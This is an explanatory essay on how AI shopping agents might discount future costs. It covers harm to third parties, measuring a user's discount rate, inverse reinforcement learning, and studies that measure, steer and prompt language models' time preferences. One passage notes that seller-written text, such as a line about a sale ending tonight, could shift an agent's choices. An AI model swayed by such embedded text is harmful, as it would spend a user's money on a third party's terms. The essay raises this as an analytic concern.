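*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) makes a similar division for AI systems. A system has direct alignment if it pursues its operator's goals, regardless of the effects on others. It has social alignment if it pursues goals consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone it affects. Korinek and Balwit ask a socially aligned system to weigh harm properly against benefits, not to eliminate every externality. The system needs a discount rate to do this for harm a century away.

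### The same purchase under four rules

Suppose the user with the workshop needs a machine for degreasing parts. The cheaper of two machines saves her $1,000 now but uses $150 more solvent a year for ten years. Some of the solvent seeps into the ground and will do $5,000 of damage to the neighbours' well 100 years from now.

At her revealed rate of 20%, the extra solvent costs $629 in today's money, so the cheaper machine leaves her $371 ahead. At a considered rate of 3%, the solvent costs $1,280, and the cheaper machine leaves her $280 behind. The $5,000 of damage to the well in 100 years is equivalent to $24 today at Nordhaus's rate of 5.5%, and $1,245 at Stern's 1.4%.

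| Rule | Value to the user | Harm to others | Total | Buy the cheaper machine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed rate of 20%, her costs only | +$371 | not counted | +$371 | yes |
| Considered rate of 3%, her costs only | −$280 | not counted | −$280 | no |
| 20% for her, 5.5% for others | +$371 | −$24 | +$347 | yes |
| 20% for her, 1.4% for others | +$371 | −$1,245 | −$874 | no |

According to The Regulatory Review's *Harnessing AI to Combat Climate Change*, Sunstein told a workshop that choice engines could reconcile people's interest in their own future with the often competing interests of others. In this case the two compete only if the agent uses her revealed rate. At 3%, the cheaper machine is bad for both her and the neighbours, so the agent can turn it down without considering the well.

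With her rate at 20%, the agent should buy the machine only if the social rate is above about 2.6%. At 2%, the rate the median expert recommended, the damage is valued at $690, so the agent should refuse the machine. At 3%, the lower of the two American rates, the damage is valued at $260, so the agent should buy it. Using either rate still keeps the agent from discounting the damage to the well at her 20%, which would value it at less than a hundredth of a cent.

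### Money that could pay for the damage

Someone who prefers market rates can object that refusing the cheaper machine is a poor way to help the neighbours. The user could set aside $371 of the $1,000 she saves and be no worse off at her own 20% discount rate. Invested at 5.5% for 100 years, the $371 would grow to about $78,000, nearly sixteen times the damage. Investing just $24 would be enough to cover the damage. On these figures, the well's future owners would be better off if she bought the cheaper machine and invested the $371 for them.

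*Climate Change and Discounting the Future*, which Sunstein wrote with the law professor David Weisbach, largely defends market rates for climate policy. They treat discounting as a way to account for opportunity costs, meaning what the same money could have earned elsewhere, and think the question of what people owe to the future should be kept apart from it. (So Sunstein, whose distinction supports the mixed rule, would probably not choose Stern's rate to go with it.)

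But nobody will make this investment. A user who discounts at 20% has no reason of her own to lock money away for a century at 5.5%, and she will presumably spend it. Her agent can't make it for her either, because a request to buy a machine doesn't authorize it to set up a trust for strangers. The neighbours will therefore have a damaged well and won't receive the $78,000.

Whether that matters depends on whether compensation must be paid or only has to be possible. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed judging a policy by whether the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never do. The cheaper machine passes that test easily if money really earns 5.5% for a century. Korinek and Balwit use a stricter standard, under which a system imposes an externality when it affects others who have neither agreed nor been compensated by the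 beneficiary. People not yet born cannot agree to the damage, so it remains an externality unless somebody compensates them.

Parfit (1981), in *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate*, explains why the payment matters. He imagines that a policy might cause genetic deformities and that the government would pay each affected child a large sum. The government could set aside much less now for a child affected in twenty years than for one affected next year, because the money would have time to grow. The later deformity is therefore cheaper to compensate, but no less bad. If the government will not pay, perhaps because it cannot tell which deformities the policy caused, the lower cost of compensation is irrelevant. Parfit worries that discounting hides this, because the later deformity still counts for less even when nobody pays.

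He also points out that some benefits cannot be reinvested. If an airport destroys a stretch of beautiful countryside, people lose the enjoyment of it every year. No one could have earned a return on that enjoyment by having it next year instead of in fifty years.

The possible-compensation test is easier to defend when a government uses it. A government makes thousands of decisions, so people who lose from one may gain from another, and it can tax the winners to compensate people who lose repeatedly. An agent buying one machine can't offset losses in either way.

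An agent can also account for opportunity costs without raising the discount rate. *The Social Rate of Time Preference and the Social Discount Rate* recommends working out how much private investment a project displaces, giving that investment extra weight for the returns it would have earned, and then discounting at the social rate. Suppose refusing the machine prevented a $371 investment for the neighbours. The $78,000 they lost would be worth about $19,500 today even at 1.4%, far more than the $1,245 of damage, so the agent should buy the machine. But if the user would have spent the $371 on herself, refusing the machine displaces no investment, and the damage outweighs her gain. Both sides could accept this method, but they would then have to settle what happens to the $371.

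If the user did agree to pay into a fund, $24 would probably not be enough. A yearly fee of 1% would leave about $1,900 after a century instead of $5,000. If the fund earned only 1.5%, as inflation-protected government bonds did when Stern answered his critics, she would have to put in about $1,128, roughly three times what she can spare. Someone would also have to find the right people in 100 years and give them the money, and the harm would have to be something that money can repair. The case for the cheaper machine is good if all these conditions are met, but the fund has to actually be set up, because the mere possibility of one won't help repair the well.

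### Costs that are hard to separate

For some purchases, the agent can separate the two kinds of cost fairly easily. A car's driver pays for its fuel, while its emissions affect everyone. The Obama administration estimated that stricter fuel economy standards would bring $633 billion in benefits. Sunstein notes that $529 billion of this was drivers' fuel savings and $49 billion came from lower carbon emissions.

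He also cites a study in which buyers would pay only 16 to 39 cents more upfront to save a dollar of future fuel costs, already discounted at 4%. Valuing the drivers' savings that way would shrink the $529 billion to between $85 billion and $206 billion and leave the carbon benefits unchanged. Other studies find that buyers give fuel costs much more weight. The mixed rule therefore leaves a large part of the calculation open until someone chooses between the revealed rate and the considered one.

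An agent could count the emissions using a price per ton of carbon, which Sunstein sets at $100 for illustration. Such a price already reflects a social discount rate, which is why Nordhaus's carbon price rose about tenfold when he tried Stern's ρ and η. An agent that used a ready-made price would therefore be adopting someone else's view of how much future harm should count, and if it discounted the same damage again, it would count the delay twice.

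Costs that the user shares with someone else are harder to handle, because each person's share takes a different rate. Suppose her business partner pays half the solvent bill, while she keeps the whole $1,000. Discounted at 20%, her half of the extra solvent costs $314 in today's money. *The Social Rate of Time Preference* recommends 3.5% for effects within a generation, and at that rate his half costs $624. The machine's advantage, before counting the well, falls from $371 to $62.

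But the partner is alive and has a discount rate of his own. If he is as impatient as she is, the agent has overruled him while trying to protect him. It would do better to ask him, or to use his rate if it knows it. The argument for a social rate is much stronger when the harm falls on people who are not yet born.

Holding two rates can also make the agent abandon its own plans, even if both rates are constant. Suppose that in thirty years the user could pay $100,000 for a repair that would spare the neighbours $1,000 of damage that same year. At 20%, her payment is worth $421 today. At 1.4%, their damage is worth $659, so the agent plans to make the payment. After thirty years, it compares $100,000 with $1,000 and cancels. Any money it spent to reserve the repair is lost, like the booking fee for her physiotherapy.

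The plan was absurd from the start, since hardly anyone thinks she should pay a hundred dollars to save her neighbours one. The agent made it because it treated her later money as almost worthless and theirs as valuable. If it used her considered rate of 3%, it would plan to pay at most about $1,600. If it used the same rate for everyone, the limit would be $1,000, and the plan would not change when the day came. An agent that uses a low social rate therefore has a reason not to combine it with a very high revealed rate. Otherwise, the user at sixty would lose money both because her younger self was impatient and because the agent was concerned for other people.

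### Whether the agent should count the harm at all

If the agent gives the neighbours' loss no weight, the $5,000 adds nothing to the calculation, whether the discount rate is 5.5%, 1.4% or zero. If it gives their loss less weight than the user's, that weight matters as much as the rate. At 1.4%, the agent will still buy the cheaper machine unless it gives their loss at least about 30% of the weight it gives hers. A weight of 10% reduces the present value of the damage from $1,245 to about $125, which over a century is the same as giving it full weight and discounting at 3.8%.

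The weight could come from the user. Korinek and Balwit point out that direct alignment takes account of other people to the extent that the operator cares about them. If the user would be upset to learn about the well, her agent can refuse the machine simply by serving her. If she doesn't care, the weight has to come from somewhere else.

The law can protect other people from some harms without a second discount rate. Korinek and Balwit argue that the rules binding an operator also bind the systems she runs, so if pollution law forbids the seepage, her agent should not buy the machine, whatever the discount rate. They also suggest taxing activities that harm others but are not bad enough to ban. A $1,245 tax on the machine would make it a bad buy for the user herself, so her agent would not need a second rate. But the government would need to choose a discount rate to set the tax, and at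 5.5% the tax would be only $24.

For cases the law does not cover, a developer could build a weight and a social rate into its agents. Korinek and Balwit want society to impose some norms directly on AI systems, partly because operators do not always follow the norms that already apply to them. But they warn that someone who acts for society and misjudges what it wants becomes a dictator. A developer could easily misjudge which harms people object to. For example, an agent that switches to a cheaper supplier takes business from the old one, but most societies accept this harm as part of competition.

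Because people disagree about so much, Korinek and Balwit would hold AI systems only to social preferences that command general agreement. Suppose everyone agrees that the workshop's neighbours count fully, but people's discount rates range from 1.4% to 5.5%. If the user gains $371 from the cheaper machine, they would all accept it if it did less than about $1,500 of damage 100 years from now, and all reject it if it did more than about $78,000. The actual damage, $5,000, lies between these limits, so the rule doesn't settle this case. Korinek and Balwit think society may agree to leave some open cases to the operator, while others need a political decision.

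Until there is such a decision, the agent could rank the machines both with and without the harm to others, as Sunstein suggests for choice engines. The user could still choose the cheaper one, but she would know about the well. If the agent included the harm only on request, many users would probably never ask, and the harm to the neighbours would get no weight.

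## Whether an agent can learn its user's rate from behaviour

An agent has to find out how its user discounts her own costs if it follows the mixed rule, or if it defers to her choices or her considered judgement. Psychologists have measured people's discount rates with short questionnaires for decades. An agent could give its user one of these, or try to infer her rate from what she buys, schedules and cancels.

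### Twenty-seven choices about money

The best-known test is the Monetary Choice Questionnaire, which Kirby, Petry and Bickel gave to heroin patients in the 1990s. (Researchers have since given it to AI models too.) It has 27 choices between a smaller sum now and a larger sum later, such as $55 today or $75 in 61 days. Under hyperbolic discounting the $75 is worth 75/(1 + 61k) today, so the two options are equally good when

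k = (75 − 55)/(55 × 61) ≈ 0.006 per day.

Someone who takes the $55 has a k above 0.006, and someone who waits has a k below it. The 27 choices test nine values of k, with three choices for each. Suppose a user takes $69 now over $85 in 91 days, which puts her k above 0.0025, but waits for the $75. The scoring method in CamCOPS's *Kirby Monetary Choice Questionnaire (MCQ)* takes the geometric mean of the two values, which gives her a k of about 0.0039. *Perceived food palatability, blood glucose level and future discounting* notes that researchers have to exclude people whose answers are less than 80% consistent.

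In *Heroin addicts have higher discount rates for delayed rewards than non-drug-using controls*, the 60 controls had an average k of about 0.013, and the 56 heroin patients discounted about twice as steeply. A payment of $100 in 30 days was therefore worth only about $56 to the average patient. The questionnaire seems to pick up a real difference between the groups, but the values of k vary a lot between samples. In a 2026 brain-imaging study, *White matter signatures of addiction diverge across opioids, cannabis and nicotine*, the mean k was 0.084 for people dependent on opioids and 0.045 for healthy controls. The ratio is much the same, but these healthy controls look more impatient than the heroin patients of 1999. Part of the gap between the studies may come from how the researchers averaged, since a few very impatient people can pull up a simple mean. An agent needs the rate itself to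 decide which refrigerator to order, and knowing only that its user is more patient than most people is not enough.

Frederick and colleagues found a far wider range across the whole literature, from zero to thousands of per cent a year, and thought that differences in method and in the people tested explained part of the spread. Even one group's answers can support very different rates. In *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time*, Wiegand (2026) reports an experiment in which students at the University of Oregon chose between tickets for an earlier $300 prize draw and tickets for a later one. In the first survey, their choices between a draw that day and one two weeks later implied a discount rate of 124% a year, but the rate was 23% when the later draw was eight weeks away. A model fitted to all the surveys, with a separate term for present bias, gave a rate of about 11%.

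Asking a user when she wants to be paid may also fail to reveal a taste for immediate pleasure, because she does not have to spend $100 on the day she receives it. Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger compared choices about money with choices about real work in *Working Over Time* (2015) and found less present bias for money. Taisuke Imai, Tom Rutter and Colin Camerer later pooled 220 estimates of present bias (β) from 28 articles. People were present-biased on average, and the type of reward was the main reason the estimates differed, although it mattered less after a correction for selective reporting.

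This suggests that an agent with access to its user's bank account could underestimate how likely she is to put off physiotherapy. But Cheung et al. (2020) found strong present bias for both money and food among 697 low-income Chinese high school students. The two measures were only moderately correlated, and the students' choices about money predicted their behaviour outside the experiment better than their choices about food did.

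### Whether last year's estimate still holds

*The Use of Nonmonetary Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research* reports that when people retake a money questionnaire a year later, their new scores agree with the old ones about as well as scores on personality tests do. *Designing and Validating a Novel Method for Assessing Delay Discounting* found weaker agreement. Among the 97 people who took the Monetary Choice Questionnaire in both phases of that study, the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.51, so the earlier scores accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the later ones.

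Even a high correlation would not show that an agent can rely on an old estimate of its user's k, because it only shows that people keep roughly the same positions relative to one another. If everybody's k doubled in a year, the correlation would be perfect, but every agent still using last year's k would be using half the correct value.

Wiegand's students took seven surveys over twelve weeks. For the 79 who completed them all, the average yearly rate implied by the eight-week choices rose from 23.2% to 47.6%. Of these students, 59% became less patient and 32% became more patient, though many of the individual changes were too small to rule out chance. Wiegand and his two co-authors do not expect people to keep growing less patient at this pace. They suspect a temporary drift, or an effect of answering the same questions so often.

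Drift in a user's discount rate is easy to mistake for present bias. Suppose a user plans physiotherapy in January and cancels it in March. She may always back out when the day comes, or she may have become less patient in general. If she has become less patient, holding her to the January plan enforces a preference she no longer has.

To tell these apart, an agent has to ask three questions. In January it asks her to choose between money now and money in eight weeks, and between money in two weeks and money in ten. Two weeks later it repeats the first question. The immediacy of the money matters to her if her two January answers differ, and she has changed if she answers the repeated question differently. Among Wiegand's students, making the earlier draw immediate hardly affected choices on a single day, and change over time explained 72% of the students' inconsistency.

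Harrison, Lau and Yoo's *Constant Discounting, Temporal Instability, and Dynamic Inconsistency in Denmark* (2024) reports one of the few experiments that follow the same people over time. Hyperbolic discounting predicts that people who change their minds will mostly switch to the smaller, earlier reward, but in the experiments of *Four days later in Cincinnati* (2012), they switched in either direction equally often. An agent that has seen its user cancel one transfer therefore has weak grounds for setting her present-bias parameter, β, below 1. It needs to see her change her mind repeatedly, and consistently in favour of smaller, earlier rewards.

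### Patient people who forecast badly

A user can look impatient because she misjudges what the future will be like. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) compares her to a driver who sees a pothole ahead, thinks it is small and hits it hard. His mistake doesn't show that he cared less about the jolt because it was a few seconds away.

In their model, a person gives equal weight to wellbeing at every date. When she imagines how good a later event will be, she gets its true value plus a random error, and the variance of the error grows in proportion to the delay, t. She knows that her imagination is unreliable, so she moves her estimate towards μ, the average value of events of that kind. If she imagines a value of s, her best estimate is

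μ + D(t) × (s − μ), where D(t) = 1/(1 + αt).

Here α is the variance of the error at a delay of one period, divided by the variance of the true values. Her errors average zero, so when μ is zero her average estimate is the true value multiplied by 1/(1 + αt). This is the formula for hyperbolic discounting, with α in place of k, even though she has no time preference.

Suppose α is 0.1 a year and a treatment would lower the user's wellbeing by 60 units now but raise it by 100 units in ten years. D(10) is 1/2, so on average she expects a benefit of 50 units and turns the treatment down. An agent that watched many such choices would infer a ten-year discount factor of 1/2. If it also had good medical data, it would know that the benefit is 100 units. But if it applied her discount factor to that benefit, it would get 50 and also turn the treatment down, repeating an error it had the information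 to avoid.

The agent should instead allow only for the errors in its own forecasts. If the variance of its errors is a fifth of the variance of hers, D(10) is 1/1.2, and the agent should value the benefit at about 83 and accept. Gabaix and Laibson hold that this kind of discounting has no bearing on what is good for her, because she would not discount this way if she were fully informed.

In any case, a single discount rate could not reproduce her choices if μ is not zero. If similar treatments bring 40 units on average, she will expect about 70 from one that brings 100 and about 25 from one that brings 10, so she undervalues the good treatment and overvalues the poor one.

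Gabaix and Laibson's patient forecaster also reverses her preferences as dates approach, because she sees near events more clearly. This is awkward for the long-run criterion, which relies on her earlier judgement, because in their model her later judgement is better informed. She also doesn't want to bind herself to the earlier judgement, so a user who asks for a locked savings account gives her agent some evidence of present bias. If she never asks for one, the agent learns little, because naive people with present bias don't ask either.

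Gabaix and Laibson cite some suggestive evidence. Monkeys seem to discount rewards by 10% a second in an abstract computer task, but hardly at all when the task resembles foraging. When researchers explained to older American workers what they would gain by claiming Social Security later, early retirement was four percentage points lower a year afterwards. None of this shows how much of a particular user's discounting comes from poor forecasts, and Gabaix and Laibson accept that true impatience and present bias also exist. An agent could find out by giving the user its forecast before she chooses. If she understands what the treatment would do for her and still turns it down, impatience becomes a more likely explanation.

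### What she wants and how long she will wait

When a user answers a questionnaire or buys a refrigerator, the agent at least knows the sums and the dates. In most other situations it has to infer what the user values as well as how she discounts it. Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning. A program observes behaviour, assumes a model of how people turn their goals into actions, and uses that model to infer the goals. Most such programs assume exponential discounting.

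*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies people who do not discount exponentially. In its example, joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit a step later is worth +30. The person discounts by 1/(1 + t). Before she joins, the whole plan seems worthwhile because its value is −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1. Once she is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home. She exercises only if she sticks to her original plan. If she is naive and does not foresee her change of preference, she joins and then goes home. If she is sophisticated and foresees it, she never joins.

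Working backwards from behaviour is harder still, because different goals can produce the same actions. Suppose two naive users, Clara and Dana, both discount by 1/(1 + t). Clara has the values in the example. Dana enjoys having a membership, mildly dislikes exercise and gets no benefit from it afterwards.

| | Joining | Exercising | Later benefit | Value of joining, beforehand | Value of exercising, at the gym |
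|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | −1 | −16 | +30 | +1 | −1 |
| Dana | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |

Clara and Dana both join and then go home. They would also slip equally often if the chance of a slip depends on how much better one option looks than the other. But an agent that removed their discounting should treat them differently. Clara would gain 30 − 16 = 14 units from exercising, so the agent should get her to go. Dana would lose 1 unit and gain nothing, so the agent should leave her alone. Watching them for longer would not help the agent work out which of them it was working for.

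Skalse and Abate prove that nearly every environment in their setting has this problem. For any goals a person might have, there are other goals that lead to the same behaviour under her own discounting but different behaviour under another discount function, as long as the two functions weight the next step differently. This is true even if the agent knows exactly how she discounts and has unlimited data. An agent that keeps its user's discount function can mistake Dana for Clara and still do what Dana would have done, so the result is a much bigger problem for an agent that tries to correct its user's present bias.

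The proof concerns what an agent can learn from behaviour alone, in one environment. In practice, an agent also knows that few people enjoy paying for a gym they never visit, and it may have seen the user exercise elsewhere. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman used prior assumptions of this sort in an early attempt, in 2015, to infer goals and biases together. Their program simulated how people with different combinations of preferences, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting would plan, and favoured the combinations that best explained the observed choices. Skalse and Abate's result does not rule out this approach, but when two explanations fit the behaviour equally well, the program's answer comes from its designers' assumptions.

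For some tasks, an agent may not need the right discount curve. In *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025) simulated an app that decides when to encourage people towards a distant goal, such as finishing their physiotherapy. The simulated people discounted a reward t steps away hyperbolically, by 1/(1 + kt), but one version of the app treated them as exponential discounters with a factor of 1/(1 + k) per step. If k is 1, both curves give a reward one step away half its value, but three steps away the exponential curve gives it an eighth and the hyperbolic curve a quarter. This version therefore never overestimates people's patience, and Moore and colleagues prove that under simplified conditions it never fails to encourage someone when they need it.

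In 1,000 small simulated worlds where the app had to learn what each action led to, the exponential version helped people more than the hyperbolic one, even though the hyperbolic version predicted their valuations better. Small errors about the world made the hyperbolic version miss more of the reminders people needed. When it did not have to learn about the world, it performed as well as an app that knew everything.

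The participants were all simulated, and their preferences did not reverse over time. The app also needed each person's k in advance, perhaps from Kirby's questionnaire. Its designers had already chosen physiotherapy as the goal, so although their method may help an agent get Clara to the gym, it would send Dana there too.

### An agent that changes what it measures

The user's behaviour may also depend on whether she is dealing with an AI. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Time is shrinking in the eye of AI*, found that people make more impatient choices when they believe an agent is an AI rather than a human. They attribute this to people associating AI with fast processing, which makes a delay feel longer.

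Petrova (2026), in *Artificial intelligence makes consumers more impatient*, describes the experiments. In one, people imagined booking a holiday and waited twenty seconds for advice from either a human specialist or a chatbot. The researchers then offered them a rebate of $30 now or $35 in four weeks. Those who had waited for the chatbot were more likely to take the $30, and four weeks felt further away to them. The effect disappeared when the researchers told people the AI deliberately took its time. In other experiments, it disappeared when the reply came at once, or when people saw a calendar date instead of a length of time.

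The rebate offer has a break-even k of about 0.006, the same as the choice between $55 and $75 in Kirby's questionnaire. If a user takes the $30 because she has just waited for her agent, she would appear to have a k above 0.006, and the agent might then use that estimate for her savings.

The error can also go the other way. When an AI had selected the car loans, people preferred shorter loans with higher monthly payments, apparently because a long loan felt longer. An agent would probably read that as patience, since they chose to pay sooner. Li and colleagues also found that borrowers on LendingTree, a platform that selects loans by algorithm, took shorter loans than the industry average in late 2022, but those borrowers may have differed in other ways. In the holiday experiment, people chose straight after waiting, so the experiment does not show whether the effect lasts. Either way,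 an agent can easily guard against it by replying quickly and giving dates.

### What asking her can settle

The agent could learn whether it works for Clara or Dana by asking one question, which it could not learn from any amount of watching. The user can also say why she cancelled in March, and whether she turned down the treatment because ten years is a long time to wait or because she doubted that it would work.

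Even if the agent asks the user for her discount rate, her answer can be unreliable. It may change with the month or the wording of the question, and she may have no settled rate to report. She also cannot say how much she will value something she cannot picture, so the agent should give her its forecast before it asks.

Asking a user for her discount rate as a yearly percentage is probably the least useful way to learn it, since few people know theirs. Often the agent does not need the rate. To choose a refrigerator, it can ask her whether she would pay $300 more now to save $50 a year for ten years. Her answer is enough to decide that purchase, but not to make decisions about her pension.

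## How current AI models weigh sooner against later

If an agent orders a refrigerator without asking its user about it, the discount rate behind its choice will come from its training. Researchers have tried to measure these default rates by giving language models the questions that psychologists give people. Rios-Sialer and colleagues put Kirby's 27 questions to a Claude model, a Gemini model and two small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. The discount rate, k, was 0.0025 per day for the smaller Qwen model and 0.0016 for the other three, compared with 0.013 for Kirby's human controls. At these rates, $100 due in 30 days is worth $93 to the smaller Qwen model, $95 to the other models and $72 to the controls.

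The models therefore look five to eight times as patient as people, but they still discount the future steeply. With a k of 0.0016 per day, $100 due in a year is worth only $63. An agent that applied this k to the refrigerator would value ten years of electricity savings at about $146, less than half of the extra $300, so it would buy the $600 model.

This calculation applies the results of a questionnaire about small sums and short delays to a ten-year purchase. It also assumes that a single k describes each model's choices, and a second test casts doubt on that. For each question, Rios-Sialer and colleagues varied the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find where the model switched between waiting and taking the money now. If the smaller Qwen model had a k of 0.0025, its switching points should have implied values close to that. The median implied k was 0.018, which is less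 patient than the human controls, and one question implied 0.657. The larger Qwen model had a switching point on only 8 of the 27 questions.

When the smaller Qwen model had to explain its reasoning before answering, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week, citing immediate access to the money. Both Qwen models' apparent patience disappeared in this second test. Rios-Sialer and colleagues ran it only on those two models, so the scores for Claude and Gemini might be more reliable.

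### A deadline that the money cannot meet

Patience is partly a matter of taste, so no answer to Kirby's questions is wrong. To test whether models' choices make sense, Rios-Sialer and colleagues also gave 30 models a question that sometimes has a right answer. The model chooses between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000) in ten years. Most versions include an instruction to pick whichever option brings the greatest benefit within a stated time. If that time is one, two or five years, only the $20,000 arrives before the deadline, so it is the right choice. Each model answered 960 versions, which differed in the deadline, the larger sum, the order and labels of the options, and the description of the decision.

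Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied Qwen3-4B-Instruct most closely. This version of the smaller Qwen model answers without reasoning first. With deadlines of one to five years, it chose money that would arrive too late between 47% and 53% of the time. It nearly always picked whichever option came first, rather than guessing at random, so swapping the two options changed its answer in at least 94% of cases. Several frontier models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the $20,000 between 95% and 100% of the time.

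The table compares four models. The last two columns show how often each chose the larger, later sum when the question gave no deadline.

| Model | Chose the sum that could arrive, deadlines of 1 to 5 years | Chose the later sum, listed second | Chose the later sum, listed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 50% | 92% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 94% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 96% | 92% |
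| GPT-5.4 | about 99% | 92% | 83% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled the deadlines perfectly, but without one it mostly chose the second option on the list. Buchanan and Foster also found that an investment's position in a menu can change how much a model values it. A shopping agent rarely has a deadline that rules out one of the refrigerators, so the shop's listing order could affect its choice more than how heavily it discounts the future.

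Rios-Sialer and colleagues doubt that the Claude models reason about deadlines. The models choose the $20,000 for every deadline under ten years and the larger sum at ten, which Rios-Sialer and colleagues attribute to a fixed cutoff. But the larger sum always arrives in year ten, so a model that checked whether each sum would arrive in time would give the same answers. The researchers also note that the smaller Claude models choose by the order of the options at 20 and 50 years. Both sums can arrive by then, so the deadline no longer settles the choice. Moving the larger payment to year three would help separate the two explanations. With a five-year deadline, a model with a ten-year cutoff would still choose the $20,000, while a model that checked the dates could choose the larger sum.

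The answers without a deadline are weak evidence of a model's discount rate. Anyone who discounts at less than about 18% a year should prefer $100,000 in ten years to $20,000 in six months, and if the later sum is $500,000, the limit rises to about 40%. A model that always waits could therefore have a rate of 1.4% or 15%, and only the lower rate would lead it to buy the efficient refrigerator. GPT-5.4 waited for the $100,000 in 20 of 32 answers and for the larger sums every time. If those answers are taken at face value, its rate is not far below 18%, so it would buy the cheap refrigerator.

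Most models chose more coherently when the prompt described a committee's decision than when it described a personal choice. This is a drawback for agents that each work for one person.

### Steering a model's activations

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tried to change the preference of Qwen3-4B-Instruct by altering its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. They recorded the activations for pairs of answers, one with a short-term outlook and one with a long-term outlook, and trained a simple classifier to tell them apart. At layer 26 of 36, the classifier was right 99.2% of the time. Its weights define a direction from short-term to long-term. Adding a multiple of this direction to the activations while the model is running should make its answers more long-term, and subtracting it should make them more short-term.

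The method worked best at layers 19 to 22, several layers before the one where the classifier was most accurate. On 20 new questions, Rios-Sialer and colleagues compared the average log-probability per word of the long-term answer with that of the immediate answer. The gap in favour of the long-term answer rose from 0.17 to 1.39, which multiplies its relative odds by about 3.4 (e^1.22).

Steering also changed the model's advice on what a team facing a major challenge should focus on. The model recommended resilience and shared purpose when steered towards the long term, and immediate communication and knowing the deadline when steered towards the short term. Somewhat stronger steering made its text incoherent.

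This is good evidence that the direction affects the time horizon of the answers, but it falls well short of showing that the direction can set a discount rate. The steering tests measured the odds and wording of answers, but not k or whether the steered model stopped choosing money that would arrive too late. A model might talk more about the long term and still buy the cheap refrigerator.

The results may not carry over to larger models either. In nine Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, Rios-Sialer and colleagues copied activations from one prompt into another and measured how much of the first prompt's preference transferred. Copying from the best single attention layer (attention layers move information between words) transferred about 90% of the preference in the smallest models, but only 18% to 30% in those with at least 4 billion parameters. They warn that the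 figures for the smallest models are unreliable. Still, if the preference spreads over more of the network as models grow, adjusting one layer may have less effect. Only the companies that run the closed frontier models can adjust those models' activations, so users cannot steer them this way.

Steering can also change more than a developer intends. In *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, Leng and Nguyen found a direction in several models' activations that controls their attitude to risk. Steering a model towards caution also raised its implied discount rate, making it less patient, whereas more cautious people tend to be more patient. A developer who made an agent more careful with a user's pension might also make it save less.

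Further training is another option. Buchanan and Foster trained one open model to match preset levels of risk aversion, and it came very close to them. A developer could presumably train a model to use a particular discount rate in the same way, but would have to choose the rate.

### Changing the preference with a prompt

Users can still change a model's behaviour through their prompts. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared models' choices under prompts that emphasized the future and prompts that emphasized the present, and called the difference the "manipulability" of a model's time orientation. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later rewards when the prompt emphasized the future, but they adapted only partly to who the decision was for and where that person lived.

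The models that handled these prompts correctly also favoured the future when they decided for themselves as AI systems. A model's choices with its own imaginary money may therefore be a poor guide to its choices with a user's money.

Describing a person to a model can also backfire. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues told the two Qwen models to answer as heroin patients, k rose by about 60% in both, while Kirby's patients had roughly twice the k of his controls. But when the larger model also had to explain its reasoning, it chose the later sum on 22 of the 27 questions, explaining that it was trying to build better habits for its recovery. It even chose $54 in 117 days over $54 at once. An agent told that its user is bad at saving might similarly act as if she were trying to improve her habits, even if she never asked it to.

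A user who wants her agent to be more patient benefits if prompts can easily change its time preference. But a shopping agent also reads text written by sellers, and a line about a sale that ends tonight might make it less patient. Mazyaki and colleagues treat manipulability as a measure of how well an assistant can adapt to people, but a user also needs to know who else can change her agent's preference.

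### Whether models have become more patient

Earlier studies found that models were less patient than people. Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, offered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a choice between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger number up to three years later, at interest rates from 5% to 200% a year. GPT-4 chose the larger amount only 16% of the time, and its answers implied discount rates of roughly 170% to 220% a year. When it had to reason step by step first, it chose the larger amount 34.5% of the time. Without step-by-step reasoning, it did so 29% of the time when asked in Malay and 4.9% when asked in Russian. GPT-3.5 chose the larger amount 22% of the time on average, regardless of the interest rate.

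Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, had nine models choose between up to $1,000 now and $1,000 after a delay of one month to fifty years. Only three passed a basic check, which required them to value money less the longer it took to arrive and to prefer some money to none. All three discounted more steeply than people had in an earlier experiment with the same design.

It would be easy to conclude that models went from impatient to patient between 2023 and 2026. But the researchers compared them with very different groups of people. When Goli and Singh repeated their questions in dollars, GPT-4's rate was 119% a year, and they compared this with studies in which people's rates were between 4% and 30%. Rios-Sialer and colleagues used Kirby's controls, who were far less patient. The table puts everyone on the same scale. (The one-year values for Kirby's questionnaire extend its curve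 beyond the delays it tested.)

| Who is choosing | Value of $100 in 30 days | Value of $100 in a year |
|---|---|---|
| People in the earlier dollar studies | $98 to $100 | $77 to $96 |
| Claude, Gemini and the larger Qwen model, 2026 | $95 | $63 |
| GPT-4, 2023 | $94 | $46 |
| The smaller Qwen model, 2026 | $93 | $52 |
| Kirby's controls | $72 | $17 |

Over 30 days, GPT-4 in 2023 was about as patient as the 2026 models, and over a year it was only somewhat less patient than the smaller Qwen model. Most of the apparent reversal therefore comes from comparing the models with different groups of people. Part of the difference between those groups may come from Kirby's small payments. The comparison between the models is also inexact, because GPT-4's earlier reward was always a month away and its rate therefore leaves out any present bias.

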